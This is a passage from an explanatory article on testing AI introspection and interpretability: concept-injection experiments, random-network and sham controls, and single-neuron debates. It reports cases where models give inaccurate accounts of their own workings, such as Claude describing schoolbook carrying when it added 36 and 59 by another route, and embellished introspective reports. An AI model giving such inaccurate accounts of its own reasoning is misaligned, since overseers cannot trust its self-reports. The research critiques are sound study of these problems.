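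5. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims a detection, names the concept, and claims the detection before the word itself appears.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is well below 20%. Lindsey found the best setting by trying many, so the 20% may be slightly too high. The model usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones took over its answer. When "vegetables" was injected strongly, for example, the model wrote only that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

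Unlike the therapy study, this one could have failed, and with Anthropic's base models, which had not yet gone through the later training that turns them into assistants, it did. They named injected concepts no more often than they reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Lindsey also tested several rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Injection makes every "yes" likelier | Unrelated questions whose answer is no | No more "yes" answers than usual |
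| The model says yes so that it can talk about bread | After a "no", it may talk about any concept it likes | Still 18% detections |
| Any disturbance has the same effect | Random patterns | 9 detections in 100, at four times the usual strength |

Even a successful answer contains much that nobody can check. When the concept "constellations" was injected, Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. The experiment supports the claim that the model detected an injected concept and correctly identified it as "constellations", but Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the rest.

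### Noticing something, but not what

Naming the concept is weak evidence that a model noticed the injection, because adding a pattern for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question is, an effect known as steering. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, therefore separated detecting an injection from identifying it. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%.

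Qwen's mistakes are the best evidence of how it reached its answers. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had some access to the content, a wrong guess for "bread" should at least be a related word like "toast". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it was, and then fill in a likely word.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that the usual check for a bias towards "yes" is too easy. A model may answer questions about plain facts correctly and still wrongly say "yes" to a strange question about neural networks. So they asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injected thought. At many layers, it answered "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was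 injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often than this when asked whether it had received an injected thought itself, so some effect remains. But they chose the better layers after seeing the results, and repeating the test with new concepts would make the case stronger.

Another study, *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that steering alone doesn't explain how at least one model names injected concepts. It tested six models that process both images and text. When the researchers injected a concept into Google's Gemma 3 27B and asked about injected thoughts, the model reported an injection and gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials. When they injected the same concepts but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it gave the exact word in 3.3%. None of the other models passed this comparison, although one couldn't follow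 the second prompt and so had no baseline.

Gemma's success depended heavily on the image and the prompt. It almost disappeared when the image showed an unrelated object instead of plain grey, and it fell to zero when the model had to report the injection before describing the image. With another wording, Gemma claimed an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when nobody had injected anything, answering "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. A false-alarm rate, even a rate of zero, therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

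A model that reports an injected pattern might be reacting to a disturbance that is still going on. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by removing the pattern before asking about it, leaving only its traces in the model's record of the earlier conversation. When asked a plain question, a smaller Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. After the model read a document on how a model might detect such traces, that probability rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. In a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

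Injection hardly changed the answers to clear factual control questions, but it moved the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Under some prompts, it moved these answers more than it moved the answer to the question about injection. So part of the effect may be that injection shifts any answer the model is unsure of. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found a strong "yes" signal in the later layers that faded just before the output, so a model's denial is poor evidence that it registered nothing.

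Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce its reports of injected thoughts. Some parts promote the answer "no" by default, and others respond to a wide range of disturbances by switching those parts off. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so it couldn't tell them apart. The finished version, at a fairly weak setting, detected 10.8% of injected thoughts with no false alarms. Suppressing a pattern associated with refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so this isn't independent confirmation, but outsiders can repeat the experiments because Gemma is public.

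Together, these results are evidence that some models, under some prompts, can report that something has disturbed their activations, and occasionally what it was. They don't make Gemini's account of its childhood any more credible, because in that case the researchers had changed nothing inside the model and so had nothing to compare the account with.

### Adding 36 and 59

A model that can detect a planted pattern may still not know how it does arithmetic. Lindsey mentions that models can misdescribe how they calculate, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a clear example, using a method called circuit tracing. Researchers build a simplified copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret, and diagram how those parts influence one another from the prompt to the answer. They then suppress or strengthen the corresponding activity in the real model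 to see whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in the model estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, the two results gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1.

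That is a correct way to add, and it leads to 95, so the explanation would have passed a check like the one on the ConceptARC rules, which compares the explanation with the answer. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately to add by whatever procedure predicted the right digits. Claude can still add, but its false explanation is a reason to doubt explanations as evidence of how a model works, including those that make the model sound thoughtful. The diagram is limited too, because it is based on a simplified copy that leaves out some of what the real model does.

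Steps that a model writes before its answer can influence the result, because the model processes them as it writes the rest. An assessor can test whether they do by changing a number in one step and letting the model continue from there. If the final answer never changes, the steps did not influence it.

### The dead salmon

Researchers who look inside a network can read too much into it as well. In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues reported putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people, and asking it what the people were feeling. When they analyzed the data without the usual correction, they found spots in the salmon's brain that looked active. The scanner measures thousands of small volumes at once. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking active by accident, about 8 out of 8,000 will. Once the researchers corrected for the number of volumes,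 the activity disappeared.

Methods for explaining a neural network can give plausible results even when the network has learned nothing. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a network's activations down into many "features", each active for only a few kinds of text. Another model then describes each feature, such as "words about baking", and a score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this method to trained language models and to copies whose internal numbers they had set at random. The random copies can't do anything useful, yet their features got similar scores. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue that several other popular methods also yield plausible explanations of random networks.

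A random network still turns the word "bread" into much the same numbers each time, so a feature that responds to "bread" can exist without any learning. The description of that feature is accurate, but the pattern it describes is in the input text, and it is a mistake to attribute it to the model.

Researchers can check a method that looks inside a model with a random-network control, which is a type of sham control. They run the same method on an untrained copy of the network, using the same texts and scoring. If judges who don't know which network is which find 80% of features meaningful in the trained network and 75% in the untrained one, the 80% is almost no evidence of what the model has learned.

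*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) shows why the baseline matters. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles and compared a puzzle-solving model's activations on three at a time. The first two puzzles required the same operation, such as recolouring, and the third required a different one. They tested whether the first puzzle's activations were closer to the second's than to the third's. In Qwen3.5-27B, this was true in up to 73% of comparisons. For puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure at the same layer was 64%.

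The 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline, because the figure for operations was already 62% at the first layer, before the model had done much with the puzzle. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure still reached 72% in the middle layers, compared with 60% for a simple list of visual features. So the model adds something, but less than the gap between 73% and 50% suggests. The result also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of "inside", since a person might equally well sort these puzzles by what has to be done. Mondorf and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve anything.

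### Do single neurons mean something?

A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. On the standard view, a language model has to handle far more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. That is why researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

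The two claims support each other less than they seem to. A neuron could serve a different function in each of twenty kinds of text and never serve two at the same time. Such a neuron would fit Anthropic's finding but contradict Cammarata's. Counting positive and negative activations separately is reasonable if the model uses them differently, but it also allows two descriptions per neuron, which makes a good fit easier to find.

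To show that the meaning is in the model and not in the reader, a claim of this kind would need to pass four tests:

- **Random network.** The same procedure should find far fewer neurons with one main job in an untrained copy.
- **New text.** Someone writes the description from one set of texts and uses it to predict the neuron's activity on another, including weak activity and texts where it should stay silent. "Words about baking" may fit the ten strongest examples and fail on the next thousand.
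- **Swapped descriptions.** Judges also rate descriptions that belong to other neurons. If they accept half of those, the descriptions are too vague, like a horoscope.
- **Intervention.** Switching the neuron off should damage the job in the description and leave unrelated jobs mostly intact.

Only the last test shows that the model uses the neuron as described. The same kind of intervention can show how a model reaches its answers to the questions about invented medicines. Suppose its answer is that the second medicine's level rises because the first blocks the enzyme that breaks down the second. A researcher with access to the model's activations can leave the text unchanged and replace the activations for the blocked enzyme with those from a question in which the first medicine blocks an unrelated enzyme. If the model relies on which enzyme is blocked, its answer should switch to "stays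 the same".

Suppose the answer switches in 85 of 100 questions, but in only 4 when the researcher inserts a random pattern of the same size. That would be good evidence that the answer depends on the enzyme, consistent with the model's explanation. If the counts are instead 5 and 4, either the explanation is wrong or the researcher replaced the wrong activations. Changing the enzyme in the text and asking again would help distinguish these possibilities, and doesn't require access to the model's internals.
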